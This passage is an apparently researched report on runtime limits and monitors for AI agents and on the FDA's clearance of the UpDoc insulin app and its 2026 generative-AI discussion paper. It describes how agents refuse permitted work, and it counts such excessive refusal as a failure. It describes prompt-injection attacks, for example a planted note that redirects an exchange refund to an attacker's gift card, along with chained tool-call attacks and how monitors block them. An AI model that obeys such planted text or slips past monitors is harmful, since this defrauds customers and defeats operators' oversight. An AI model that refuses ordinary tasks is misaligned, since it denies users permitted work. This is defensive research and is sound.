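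To estimate how often a person would have to step in, Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to 1,209 recorded runs of an agent doing harmless tasks. They counted 1,904 requests for approval, about 1.6 per run. At that rate, an agent handling 1,000 tasks a day would need about 13 hours of staff time daily if each approval took 30 seconds. That could still be much cheaper than having people do the tasks. The greater worry is that someone who sees hundreds of harmless requests a day will start approving them without reading them. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) caution in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that having an operator present does not guarantee oversight.

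Automatic blocking can also reduce how much work an agent completes. Ray ran an agent through 949 test episodes containing text planted to hijack it. A strict monitor based on a small language model cut the share of successful attacks from 4.7% to 0.4%, but it blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. A more lenient monitor blocked 12% of calls and barely affected the agent's work, but the reduction in successful attacks was not statistically significant.

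In another comparison, a few attacks succeeded only when the strict monitor was on. Blocking a call changes what the agent tries next, so a maker can't predict how the agent will behave with a monitor from records of it running without one, and has to test the agent and monitor together.

How much usefulness a maker gives up depends on the agent's job. A refund agent might need free text for only a small share of its replies, so it could work well within tight limits. An agent that negotiates contracts does most of its work in free text, and it could do little if restricted to approved sentences.

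After reviewing 240 testing practices, Richard and colleagues concluded that the evidence doesn't support broad claims about an agent's overall behavior. They also concluded that narrower claims, including ones about limits that software enforces at runtime, could be supported if the methods mature. For the refund agent, an authority could check the monitor and every route by which the agent can pay, then approve the claim that no customer will receive more than $300 a day. The claim that the agent never misleads customers would still depend on tests of the agent itself, with the uncertainty those tests involve.

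## Proposed envelopes for AI agents and how they performed in tests

In 2025 and 2026, researchers proposed many ways to limit an AI agent to an envelope of permitted actions. The best-tested proposals put a monitor between the agent and its tools, as in the refund example. Others, which have been tested much less, make the agent's permissions depend on current evidence or on a certificate for one version of the agent. Nearly all the published results come from benchmarks with simulated users or planted attacks, so an authority can't use them to estimate how often an agent would break its limits in a real shop or bank.

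### Blocking listed actions

AgentSpec (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) is a small language for writing rules about an agent's actions. Each rule has a trigger, a set of conditions and one or more responses. Suppose a user asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob. The trigger is a transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user. The agent sends the money at once if Bob is the user's son, but waits for the user's consent if he is a new colleague.

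A rule can also stop the agent, run a preset action, or have the agent's language model reconsider its plan. Reconsidering is a weak exit response because it returns the decision to the model that proposed the action.

AgentSpec allows any action that matches no rule, so its envelope includes everything the rule writers did not think to forbid. This makes AgentSpec easy to add to an existing agent, but an authority would struggle to show that everything inside the envelope is acceptable.

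Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 750 risky requests, such as posting sensitive files online. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them. In 58 of the 89 cases they missed, the code did not contain the requested flaw. Excluding those 58, the rules flagged about 91% of the programs. People then inspected the flagged programs and let about one in six run because it was harmless.

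They also tested a robot agent on 250 dangerous instructions, such as pouring water onto a laptop. Without rules, it carried out 79% of the instructions in the worst category. With rules, it carried out none, but its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Each rule check took 1 to 3 milliseconds, compared with 10 to 25 seconds for a whole task.

Those rules had an advantage because the researchers wrote them for the same kinds of risk that the tests contained. In a harder test, the researchers showed a language model a tenth of the risky coding cases and had it write the rules. Its rules caught 87% of the risky code in the remaining cases. Some of its rules for the robot were too crude. One banned all pouring, which would also stop the robot from watering a houseplant.

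### A proved check on each tool call

LeanGuard has the opposite default, so a tool call goes ahead only if a rule permits it. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, write the rules in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. For each proposed call, the monitor assembles a context c, which contains the call, facts from the operator's database and a record of earlier events. It then selects the rules that apply to c. These are the permits P, the requirements R and the prohibitions F. The decision D is

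D(c) = allow ⇔ (∃p ∈ P: p(c)) ∧ (∀r ∈ R: r(c)) ∧ (∀f ∈ F: ¬f(c)) ∧ ErrorFree(c).

The monitor allows a call only if at least one permit holds, every requirement holds, no prohibition holds, and it can evaluate all of them without an error. Missing data counts as an error, so the monitor blocks the call.

Suppose a customer wants to exchange an item. An attacker has planted a note in the data that the agent reads, telling it to put the price difference on the attacker's gift card. The agent obeys and proposes the exchange. If a permit covers exchanges, the monitor finds:

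- **Permit:** exchanges are an allowed type of action. True.
- **Requirement:** the order belongs to this customer. True.
- **Requirement:** the gift card is on the customer's account. False.
- **Requirement:** the customer has confirmed this exact exchange. False.
- **Prohibitions:** none applies. True.
- **Errors:** none. True.

Any false term blocks the call. The agent receives the names of the failed rules and a hint to ask the customer. If the customer then confirms an exchange that uses a card on the account, every term is true and the call goes through. The planted note cannot count as confirmation because the monitor never treats text in a tool's output as evidence.

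A confirmation covers one exact action and works once. The monitor also records each call before sending it, so the agent can't repeat a single-use action, such as a refund, while the outcome is unknown.

Rules can also depend on earlier events. For example, a rule can require the agent to look up a flight before canceling it. Such rules help against attacks that chain together individually harmless tool calls. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark in which these attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

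Sankar and colleagues proved that the program allows only calls that satisfy the formula. The proof covers every policy and every context, and it does not depend on the language model. It guarantees compliance with the operator's policy only if the database facts are accurate, every consequential call passes through the monitor, and the rules express the policy correctly.

The researchers tested five versions of the Qwen model on simulated customer service for a shop, an airline and a telecom company. Over 1,390 conversations, the unguarded agents made at least 33 calls that the rules forbid. With LeanGuard they made none. The proof predicts this, so the effect on task completion is more informative. The share of tasks completed fell from 72.7% to 70.9%, a difference that chance could explain. When the monitor refused calls without giving reasons, the share fell to 68.9%, a statistically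 significant drop.

A second benchmark, DTap, tested resistance to attacks in seven fields. The agent could read the customer's records but had no permission to change anything.

| Measure | Unguarded | With LeanGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks in the instructions that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| Attacks hidden in data that succeeded | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| Honest tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |

Much of this protection came from making the agent nearly useless, since many honest tasks involve changing something. Telecom is a fairer test because its honest tasks rarely involve changes. There, the success rate of attacks in the instructions fell from 55.1% to 2.4%, and the agent still completed about 75% of honest tasks.

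LeanGuard also does little to stop an agent from writing harmful replies. In customer service and travel, attacks whose harm was in the reply itself succeeded in 41.0% of conversations without LeanGuard and 30.2% with it.

### Turning a written policy into rules

LeanGuard needed 45 rules, in 583 lines of code, to cover 43 customer service tools. A language model drafted the rules and people corrected them. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) automates more of this work. A language model extracts candidate rules from the operator's written policy, and ordinary software then checks each candidate against the tools' definitions. The rules that pass run in a monitor that decides within microseconds and never calls a language model.

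The comparison matters because many of the extracted rules would not have worked. The software repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules for an airline and 13% of those for a shop. One clause about authenticating the user before any action became a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that perform the authentication, so no conversation could have got past the first step.

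Other bad rules look sound until someone tries them, so Yu and colleagues replay each rule on recorded conversations from an unguarded agent. In a development test, this exposed a rule that would have refused 95.9% of the relevant calls in conversations where the agent had completed its task correctly.

In simulated airline service, 234 of the unguarded agent's 353 changes to bookings and other records broke the policy (66.3%). With Nomos, 3 of 116 changes did (2.6%). In the shop test, the rate fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. The 66.3% figure is probably somewhat inflated, because it would have been 36.8% under a more permissive reading of the policy's confirmation clause.

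The airline agent made a third as many changes under Nomos, yet it became better at completing the same task on repeated attempts. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), which reports similar gains from four hand-written checks, suggests that a forbidden change can alter the records so that the agent can no longer finish the task correctly, and that blocking the change gives it another chance.

The source of the rules also affects which attacks get through. In *Progent* (2025), a language model writes a new policy for each task and updates it as the agent works. Yu and colleagues compared Progent with Nomos on a banking benchmark, using the same agent model for both. They ran the competing system, Progent, themselves, and the benchmark has only 16 legitimate tasks.

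| Condition | Attacks that succeeded | Honest tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Unguarded | 46.5% | 79.2% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 62.5% |
| Nomos | 0.0% | 70.8% |

Twelve of the 16 attacks that succeeded against Progent involved two requests to pay a bill. Neither request named the account to pay, so a policy written from the request could not specify the recipient and allowed the attacker's account number. The bank's general policy, which Nomos enforces, allows payments only to accounts that the user has named or that appear in past transactions.

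That rule also blocked an honest payment because the account number appeared only in the bill. In 8 of 288 attacked runs, the agent made the payment that the attacker had ordered. The policy allowed it because the customer had paid the recipient before.

### Tracking where information came from

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, separates an agent's plan from the data the agent reads. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works. Suppose a user asks an agent to find a colleague's email address in a chat channel and send her the time of a meeting.

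1. A "privileged" language model reads the request and writes a short program with three steps: read the channel, extract the address, send the message. It never sees the channel's contents.
2. A second, "quarantined" model reads the channel and extracts the address. It has no access to tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its source and with the people allowed to read it.
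4. Before each tool call, a policy checks the labels on the call's inputs and allows or refuses the call.

A malicious message in the channel can't add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never reads the message. The message could still make the second model return the attacker's address. A policy that accepts only trusted recipients would block this, but also the legitimate request, since the colleague's real address comes from the same channel.

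The protection against new steps follows from the design if the user's request is trustworthy and the interpreter works, but it isn't backed by a machine-checked proof like LeanGuard's. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) objects that the programs use a restricted form of Python, whose flexible features make strong guarantees about information flow difficult.

According to Yu and colleagues' summary of CaMeL's original tests, the attack success rate fell to zero for some models. In the headline setup, the agent completed 77% of tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it. Across six model setups, CaMeL reduced task completion by 3 to 32 percentage points.

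Nikolaou and colleagues later ran CaMeL with a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, on 97 tasks that contained no attacks. It completed 49. In 22 of the failures, the program did not do what the user had asked. CaMeL's policies blocked at least 17 of the other 26. The tasks were not also run without CaMeL, so it is unclear how many of the 22 failures it caused. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that fewer tasks will fail as models get better at planning and writing code, though this would help with failed programs more than with blocked ones.

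*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) checks the source of information without asking the agent to write its whole plan in advance. Every tool call requires a signed permission. In the paper's banking example, a permission to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment, and the monitor issues it only if a trusted source supports the recipient's details. Across 949 attacked tasks on one benchmark and 1,054 on another, no attack succeeded against an agent running on GPT-5.4. For the models tested, the share of user tasks completed under attack stayed within 4.2 percentage points of the unguarded agent's. Each result comes from a single run, and the system's developers also wrote the benchmark policies. An operator who wrongly marked a source as trusted would lose the protection.

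### Requiring fresh evidence for each action

An action can be on the permitted list while the reasons for permitting it are out of date. Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, proposes a Runtime Assurance Contract, under which an agent may take a consequential action only if it passes every mandatory check at that moment. The checks ask whether

- the action is within the agent's authority,
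- the information behind it is fresh and traceable,
- the records of earlier steps are complete,
- this version of the component may do this task,
- any reviewer the action needs is qualified and available in time, and
- no earlier failure remains unresolved.

An unknown result counts as a failure. For example, an agent preparing a medication order with an outdated list of the patient's medicines has to refresh the list first. If the order also needs a clinician's approval and no clinician can respond by the deadline, the order waits or stops. An approval lapses if the information, the rules or the component changes before the agent acts.

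Zabolotnii contrasts this with adding up risk scores. A software vendor's introductory example gives three risks the weights 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, and quarantines a message if the total reaches 0.6. A message with an 85% chance of being a request for someone's password scores only 0.45 × 0.85, or about 0.38, and gets through because low scores on the other two risks offset the high one.

To compare the two methods, Zabolotnii constructed 174 file changes that a coding agent might propose, half of them violations. The vendor's weights and threshold let through 56 of the 63 changes that should have been blocked. The contract's checks let through none of the 63, but they missed 7 of the 24 violations that needed human review. Zabolotnii then improved the checks until they caught every violation, though they also refused two of the 87 harmless changes.

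Those perfect scores were a poor guide to how the contract would perform on new cases. A language model from another company wrote 124 of them after seeing only the declared policy and a public description of the checks, and the contract let through 35 of the 79 violations. Some were arguable, such as fake passwords that the detector ignores by design. Setting those aside, Zabolotnii counted 16 misses among 62 violations that the checks should have caught (26%). Eight of the misses disabled software tests in ways the detector did not recognize, and seven hid credentials in unfamiliar formats.

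Changing the decision method would not have prevented these misses, because neither the contract nor the scoring system can act on a risk that no detector reports. When the threshold was no higher than the smallest weight, a single detected risk was enough to block an action, so the scoring system made the same decisions as the contract. For an authority, the lesson is that someone other than the envelope's designer should write the test cases.

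There is no evidence of how the contract performs in deployment. In another test, on 72 simulated attempts to merge code, it did no better than a conventional system that enforced the same policy. Zabolotnii did not measure how much delay refusals would cause or how much work human reviewers would face.

Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, try to deal with risks that a check on one action would miss. Their rule allows an action x only if

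S(x) ≥ U(x) + SB(x) + RG(x) + ε.

Here S estimates the agent's capacity to act correctly, and ε is a safety margin. The other three terms estimate risk. U rises when the agent's behavior drifts from its usual pattern, and SB rises when the system treats one group of people differently from another. RG covers sequences of actions. For example, one transfer of $4,800 may be ordinary, but five in a row to the same account may be an attempt to stay below a reporting threshold.

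Marín and Chaudhary have written software for this but have not published quantitative tests of it. They present the three terms as a conjecture about where unseen risk comes from and allow for other terms. As written, the rule could also let a high enough S outweigh a serious risk, which is the kind of compensation Zabolotnii warns about. The software partly avoids this by letting each stage of the check tighten an earlier decision but never relax it. Until there are test results, an authority would have no basis for choosing ε or believing that the risk estimates are high enough.

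### Certifying one version of an agent

The Agent Operational Envelope comes closest to a product approval. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) defines it by the actions an agent may take, the subjects it may deal with, the safety rules it must always follow, the regulations that apply, and how independently it may act.

One proposed envelope is for an agent that looks for money laundering. The agent may flag a suspicious transaction, file two kinds of report with the authorities or pass a case to a person, but it may not approve a loan. It must never tell customers that it has reported them. It works independently within these limits and refers uncertain cases to a person. A record of the agent's work complies with the envelope if every step uses a permitted action, stays within the permitted subjects and satisfies all the rules.

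Before release, the developer would run the agent through simulated cases. The developer would approve an agent that passes at least 95% of them, require a person's decision on one that passes 80% to 95%, and reject the rest. An approved agent would receive a signed certificate for one combination of code, model version and ontology (the formal description of the industry's roles, terms and regulations). Changing any of the three would void the certificate, so the approval covers only a fixed configuration, although the agent may act freely within an envelope.

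Tuan and Sanyal's pilot tested a way of writing the simulated cases from the ontology, not whether the envelope prevents violations. They generated 450 cases with each of four methods and compared them with 125 legal requirements in finance, insurance and healthcare. The cases written from the ontology covered 48.3% of the requirements, compared with 33.1% for cases built around imagined users. The improvement over simply prompting a language model was not statistically significant. The certificate is supposed to require 95% coverage, which the pilot fell far short of, and no agent in it reached the 95% pass rate either.

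Tuan founded the company that develops the platform. The part that would block uncertified agents is still only a design, and Tuan and Sanyal call the two pass marks illustrative. With a pass mark of 95%, an agent could fail one case in 20 and still be approved, even if its failures include telling a suspect about a report.

### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | What it bounds | Who writes the boundary | Proved or measured | After a change of model |
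|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Actions that match a rule | Developers or users, sometimes from a language model's draft | Measured | Rules still apply; results need new tests |
| LeanGuard | Tool calls, given the records and earlier events | People, correcting a language model's draft | Check proved; cost measured | Proof still holds; cost changes |
| Nomos | Tool calls, given the written policy | A language model and checking software, from the operator's policy | Measured | Rules still apply; tested on two agent models |
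| CaMeL | The agent's plan and the data its tools receive | A language model writes the plan; developers write the data policies | Plan protected by design; attacks and cost measured | Separation remains; cost varies widely |
| Runtime Assurance Contract | Consequential actions, given current evidence | The organization responsible for the agent | Measured on constructed cases only | Pending approvals lapse |
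| Agent Operational Envelope | Actions, subjects and independence of one agent | Developers, from a formal description of the industry | Neither, for the envelope itself | Certificate void |
| Marín and Chaudhary's rule | Estimated risk of each action | Developers choose the estimates and margin | No quantitative tests | New behavior may register as drift |

Nomos provides the most direct evidence that a boundary can still work after the model is replaced. When Yu and colleagues replaced the airline agent's model with Llama-3.3-70B and kept the same rules, the share of changes that broke the policy fell from 86.9% to 7.1%. The guarded agent made only 28 changes, so the 7.1% figure is imprecise.

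A boundary's effect on task completion varies more. When LeanGuard explained its refusals, the completion rate of one of the five Qwen models was 4.4 percentage points higher than without the guard, while another's was 6.5 points lower. A maker would therefore have to measure the effect again for each new model.

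## Medical agents and the FDA: the UpDoc clearance and the 2026 discussion paper

Most of the envelopes that researchers have proposed for AI agents exist only in benchmarks, but the FDA has already cleared a medical product that its maker markets as agentic, along with a plan for changing it. The product, UpDoc, is an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. The FDA cleared it on December 23, 2025, after an 85-day review. Its maker, UpDoc, Inc., announced it in June 2026, describing it as the first cleared medical software to use patient-facing large language models, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026).

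### Where the insulin dose comes from

UpDoc consists of a web portal for clinicians, a phone app for patients and a cloud application, according to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*. The cloud application contains a Conversation Service, which the maker also calls the UpDoc Agent, and a Clinical Service.

The clinician writes the treatment plan in the portal, specifying the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the rule for adjusting the dose, the target blood sugar range, and the response to symptoms and to high or low readings. UpDoc computes every dose from this plan. The law firm Steptoe, in *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, describes the dosing logic as a fixed algorithm and notes that the language model handles only the conversation.

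Suppose a doctor prescribes 20 units of long-acting insulin a day, with a rule that adds 2 units whenever the average morning reading is above 130 mg/dL. An adjustment might go like this:

1. The patient tells the app that this morning's reading was 145.
2. The Conversation Service turns the sentence into a number.
3. The dosing logic averages that number with other recent readings, applies the doctor's rule and arrives at 22 units.
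4. The software checks the change against its limits. By default, a dose may change by at most 20% at a time, which here is 4 units.
5. The Conversation Service tells the patient the new dose.

A symptom can interrupt this. According to the company's summary, which the FDA published with its clearance letter (FDA (2025)), UpDoc follows the doctor's plan if the plan covers the symptom, and this may change the dose. If the plan doesn't cover it, UpDoc locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

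The language model doesn't choose doses, so it can't choose one outside the plan. In runtime assurance terms, it is a sensor here, not a controller. But it can give the dosing logic a wrong input. If the patient says 115 and the software records 150, the dosing logic may raise a dose that should have stayed the same.

The 20% limit contains the damage from a single mistake, but three wrong increases in a row, each at the limit, would raise a 20-unit dose to nearly 35 units unless the doctor's maximum dose stopped the climb first. Patients can avoid misheard readings by connecting a glucose meter that sends its data directly, but a meter can't report symptoms. A patient who mentions feeling "a bit wobbly" may have low blood sugar, and if the Conversation Service doesn't record that as a symptom, the lock never triggers.

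### What UpDoc may change without a new review

The clearance includes a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's summary refers to six categories of change but lists only five. The company's summary also has five, so "six" is probably a slip. UpDoc may

1. adjust default values and clinical definitions, such as the target range, the number of readings in an average, the highest dose a clinician can set and the symptoms the system recognizes,
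2. add newly approved insulins and update dose ranges to match clinical guidelines,
3. add dosing features, such as carbohydrate counting at meals,
4. improve the interface, for example by adding Spanish or Mandarin, and
5. accept data in new ways, such as from another glucose monitor or by voice command.

Every change must keep the dosing logic deterministic, so that the same inputs always produce the same dose, and must not alter the core clinical decision-making. Each new version must pass all of its automated tests. Data from a new source must match manually entered values exactly.

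The deterministic rule stops UpDoc from handing the calculation to a language model under the plan. It doesn't ensure that the calculation is correct, since a fixed formula with a wrong number in it gives the same wrong dose every time. Carbohydrate counting is a new calculation for UpDoc, but the older product that served as its predicate already offers it.

The plan lets the maker raise the highest dose a clinician can set. This change is more delicate because it widens the envelope of actions and moves one of the limits that protect patients while the software runs. Clinical experts must review the change first, but the published documents give no ceiling for the new maximum.

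None of the five categories mentions replacing the language model, so that change would fall under the FDA's ordinary rules and might need a new submission.

A perfect test score is also weaker evidence for a language model than for a formula. If the Conversation Service gets all 300 spoken readings in a test right, the rule of three excludes only error rates above 1%. With 1,000 patients each reporting once a day, an error rate just under 1% would produce almost ten wrong readings daily.

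### The evidence the FDA accepted

The company ran no clinical tests for its submission, and the FDA marked the heading for clinical studies "Not applicable". The evidence consisted of software and cybersecurity tests, and usability studies in which patients and clinicians carried out the critical tasks. The published documents don't include the number of participants or an error rate for the Conversation Service.

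The package could be this light because UpDoc came through the 510(k) route, with an insulin app called d-Nav as its predicate. Both products calculate the next dose from blood sugar readings, and both limit how much the dose can change at once. Patients type their data into d-Nav, but with UpDoc they can also talk or chat. The company listed this as one of the key differences but described it as another way to enter data. The consultancy Innolitics, in *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), connects UpDoc to earlier clinical research, but the clearance was not based on a clinical study.

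Usability studies are a reasonable test of a new way to enter numbers, but they would be a poor test of medical advice. A patient who can talk to an app about insulin will eventually ask it for such advice, including whether to skip a meal or stop another drug.

### An agent or a dose calculator?

The FDA classified UpDoc as a drug dose calculator, under a regulation whose title refers to lung-function calculators. The company describes a broader platform on which clinicians can deploy AI agents that connect to patients' records and perform care tasks, but the clearance covers only insulin instructions for type 2 diabetes under a clinician's plan. Innolitics' later article *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes what the FDA cleared as "conversation on the outside and a deterministic protocol on the inside".

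The Conversation Service may vary its wording and perhaps its next question, but the doctor's plan determines the medical decision. UpDoc's clearance is good evidence that a regulator can clear a fixed protocol with a conversational interface, but it is almost no evidence about an agent that picks the treatment. The design also works only where a doctor can write the rule down beforehand, so it suits adjusting insulin well but not working out why someone has chest pain.

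The distinction helps explain a puzzle in the press coverage. After UpDoc's announcement, a spokesperson for the FDA's parent department told the trade outlet MedTech Dive that the FDA "has not yet authorized" a device that uses generative AI, which produces text or images. In an article that also quotes UpDoc's chief executive, MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market uses the technology in a regulated way.

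UpDoc's clearance is a public record, so the spokesperson can be right only under a narrow definition of a generative device. Innolitics quotes the FDA's principle that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices". In UpDoc, the FDA reviewed a dose calculation, and neither the decision summary nor the clearance letter mentions AI or a language model. The most likely explanation is that the FDA doesn't count a device as generative when the model only collects data and passes on instructions.

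MedTech Dive's broader statement is harder to defend because voice and chat are part of the cleared device. If the company's account of its technology is accurate, a regulated product that uses generative AI exists. There is no public record of the FDA authorizing such a product to make the medical decision.

### The FDA's risk grid for generative AI

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper about devices that might go further. According to the agency's page for the paper, it is neither draft nor final guidance, changes no policy and leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers. It asked 26 questions, with comments due by October 19. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's 2019 paper on machine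 learning took years to become guidance, so formal policy could take a long time.

The discussion paper opens with a grid for judging risk. One axis is how independently a function acts, and the other is how badly a wrong output could hurt someone. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists the four levels of independence: giving information without directing anyone, directing the user towards an action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting entirely alone.

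Risk depends on both axes. Software that independently prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than software that independently starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. According to Innolitics, advice on adjusting long-acting insulin ranks high even though it is only information. UpDoc gives this kind of advice, so a product that generated the same advice with a language model could face much stricter requirements than UpDoc did.

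The FDA would judge a function by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not make a strong recommendation less directive. The agency would also assess whole conversations, since an AI system can begin with general facts and end by telling the patient what to do. It might rate a function as riskier when the user is a patient rather than a clinician, because patients are less able to spot a wrong answer.

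Covington points out that the grid is not yet usable because the FDA has not said how much evidence each region requires or how the regions relate to its three existing classes of device.

### Ten things to test

The FDA reasons that nobody can test every input to an open-ended system, so it is considering a two-stage evaluation. In the first stage, benchmarking, testers would run the device on large sets of standard cases without involving patients. They would test the finished device, including its prompts, data sources and safeguards, rather than the underlying model alone.

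Innolitics lists ten elements, from which a maker would select those that fit the device's use and risk.

| Element | What testers would look for |
|---|---|
| Recognizing emergencies | Sending patients for care too late, or when they don't need it |
| Staying within scope | Leaving the approved task, or refusing questions that belong to it |
| Expressing uncertainty | False confidence about disputed or outdated facts |
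| Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, special groups of patients |
| Gathering information | Missing follow-up questions, settling on a diagnosis too early |
| Calculation | Doses by weight or kidney function, unit conversions, impossible values |
| Communication | Clarity, empathy, pressure on patients, encouraging blind trust |
| Robustness | Different answers to repeated or reworded questions |
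| Performance across groups | Accents, dialects, literacy and demographics |
| Agentic competence | Planning, tool errors and human checkpoints |

**Scope adherence** is the closest of these to an envelope's membership check. Testers would try to push the device out of its approved task with hostile prompts, instructions hidden in data, emotional appeals and long, wandering conversations. Suppose a patient asks an insulin app about breakfast, then about losing weight, then about weight-loss drugs, and finally whether to stop taking blood pressure pills. Each question is a small step from the last, but answering the final one is far outside the app's purpose. An app could stay within scope by refusing nearly everything, so the FDA would also count excessive refusal as a failure.

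A good score here shows only that the attacks tested didn't work. Even if 1,000 hostile prompts fail to change the app's behavior, another one might succeed.

**Agentic competence** applies only to devices that carry out multi-step tasks. Testers would check whether the agent keeps its plans inside a safety envelope, detects when a tool has failed, and stops to involve a person before taking an irreversible action. For example, an agent that gets an error message after ordering a blood test should check whether the order went through before trying again.

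A monitor between an agent and its tools can force the agent to stop for a person, while a benchmark can show only that the agent usually does so. The FDA would test the whole configured device, so a maker could get credit for adding such a monitor.

Makers would have to set their methods and passing scores in advance and use judges independent of both the maker and the model's developer. A judge may be a language model if it meets the same standard. The FDA recognizes that public benchmarks are flawed because a model may have seen the questions in training. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the agency asks whether outside bodies could keep secret test sets.

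Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, argues that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are less new than they sound, because they are essentially the verification and validation that device makers already do. Her stronger criticism is that the FDA never explains how a maker should derive pass marks for a device whose outputs vary. That gap matters more than the terminology, because a regulator can't use a benchmark to decide whether to approve a device unless the pass mark is justified.

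### Confirmation with real patients

The second stage would check the device in realistic use. The FDA describes five methods, in rising order of rigor:

1. run the device on records of past patients,
2. run it alongside real care with its outputs hidden ("shadow deployment"),
3. have it talk with actors trained to play patients,
4. have clinicians judge its work on real cases, or
5. run a prospective study, perhaps a randomized trial.

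Not every device would need the last.

Shadow deployment suits software that gives one answer to one scan. It is less informative for conversational software or agents, because each new input depends on the device's previous output. The patient never hears the device's questions, so nobody learns how the patient would have answered. Testing with actors partly solves this problem, but actors follow a script and may not respond as a frightened patient would.

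The choice of comparison could determine whether many devices pass review. Wilson Sonsini reports that the FDA is considering comparing a device's output with an agreed correct answer, a panel of qualified clinicians, or typical clinicians in practice. The agency also asks whether to compare a device with the care a patient would otherwise get, which may be a long wait for a specialist or no care at all. A device that is worse than a specialist could pass that last comparison and still help such patients. But once it is on sale, patients who do have a specialist may use it too.

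### Accepting more uncertainty before sale

The paper's most consequential question is whether the FDA should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if its maker monitors it more closely once it is on the market. Makers would rerun the benchmarks, have clinicians review samples of real outputs, and watch for drift.

Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions, strongly supports the trade. It argues that a study before sale measures one version on one population, while monitoring catches failures that no one could have predicted and costs money only once the product is earning some. Innolitics's clients would benefit from the trade, but its argument about unforeseen failures is still a good one.

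It is weaker for failures that a larger test would have found. Suppose a device makes a harmful error in 0.5% of conversations. It has about a 22% chance of completing 300 test conversations without one, and practically no chance of completing 3,000. If the FDA accepts the smaller test and clinicians then review a random 1% of real conversations, on average about a hundred patients will have received a harmful error by the time a reviewer sees the first one. That single error won't prove that the rate is too high.

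The trade makes most sense where errors are mild or easy to reverse and where the maker starts with few patients, and least sense in the severe half of the FDA's grid. Lenz notes that the FDA's device center has offered a version of this trade in earlier guidance but, in her experience, has been reluctant to go through with it.

### Models that someone else controls

Many device makers will build on a foundation model from another company, which may update it on its own schedule. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a range of possible controls on changes, from keeping an internal record to getting FDA authorization first, with change control plans in between. The agency asks how a device maker would detect an update and mentions contracts and technical controls as possibilities.

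The 2026 discussion paper also proposes voluntary master files. A model's developer would give the FDA confidential information about the model's architecture, training data and known failures in healthcare, along with promises to announce updates. Device makers could refer to the file without seeing its confidential contents. A lawyer told MedTech Dive that the idea resembles existing master files for drugs, which let the maker of a gel capsule give the FDA its recipe without revealing it to the drug company.

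A master file would not authorize the model for any medical use, and device makers would still have to prove their products safe and effective. The FDA concedes that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make a voluntary file useful. Medical products may be a small part of a large developer's business, so the device makers who most need the file may have little power to obtain one.

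In a separate set of questions in the discussion paper, the FDA asks whether agents need extra evaluation because they act in several steps, use outside tools and leave fewer chances for human review. The FDA proposes no special framework for agents.

### Licensing software like a doctor

Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) quotes the FDA describing its approach as "inspired, at a high level" by the way clinicians earn their credentials. The comparison is apt because a medical license is already a kind of envelope approval. Examiners sample a doctor's knowledge rather than testing her on every patient she might meet. Senior doctors supervise her early work, her license and specialty limit what she does, and a board can suspend her.

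This provides a way to gather evidence about judgment in cases nobody listed, which change plans and runtime monitors do not. It also suggests how an agent could become more independent. A new doctor treats patients under supervision for years before working alone, and an agent could likewise be given a wider envelope based on its record. Software is easier to test than a doctor in some ways, because a maker can give it the same exam ten thousand times, and a result for one copy holds for every identical copy in the same configuration.

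The analogy with doctors fails in several places, starting with the exam. A good exam score predicts a doctor's work partly because examiners also know that doctors have trained for years and have ordinary human common sense. A language model may answer a hard question correctly, then get it wrong when someone rewords it. The FDA's robustness tests address this, but they can't replace what examiners already know about doctors.

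Doctors also change slowly, while a developer can replace a model overnight with one that has not been tested. A software license would therefore have to apply to a specific configuration, with rules for what carries over when the configuration changes. Those rules would serve the same purpose as change control plans.

A third difference is scale. One doctor's bad habit affects her own patients, while a fault in a widely used model can reach patients on the same day in every hospital that uses it. A second opinion also helps less if it comes from the same model.

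Finally, a doctor can be sued, fined or lose her license, which presumably makes her more careful. Withdrawing a product punishes its maker, who may not be the party that could have prevented the harm. There is also a legal problem in the United States, where the states license doctors and the FDA regulates devices. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job.

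### What industry, clinicians and patients want

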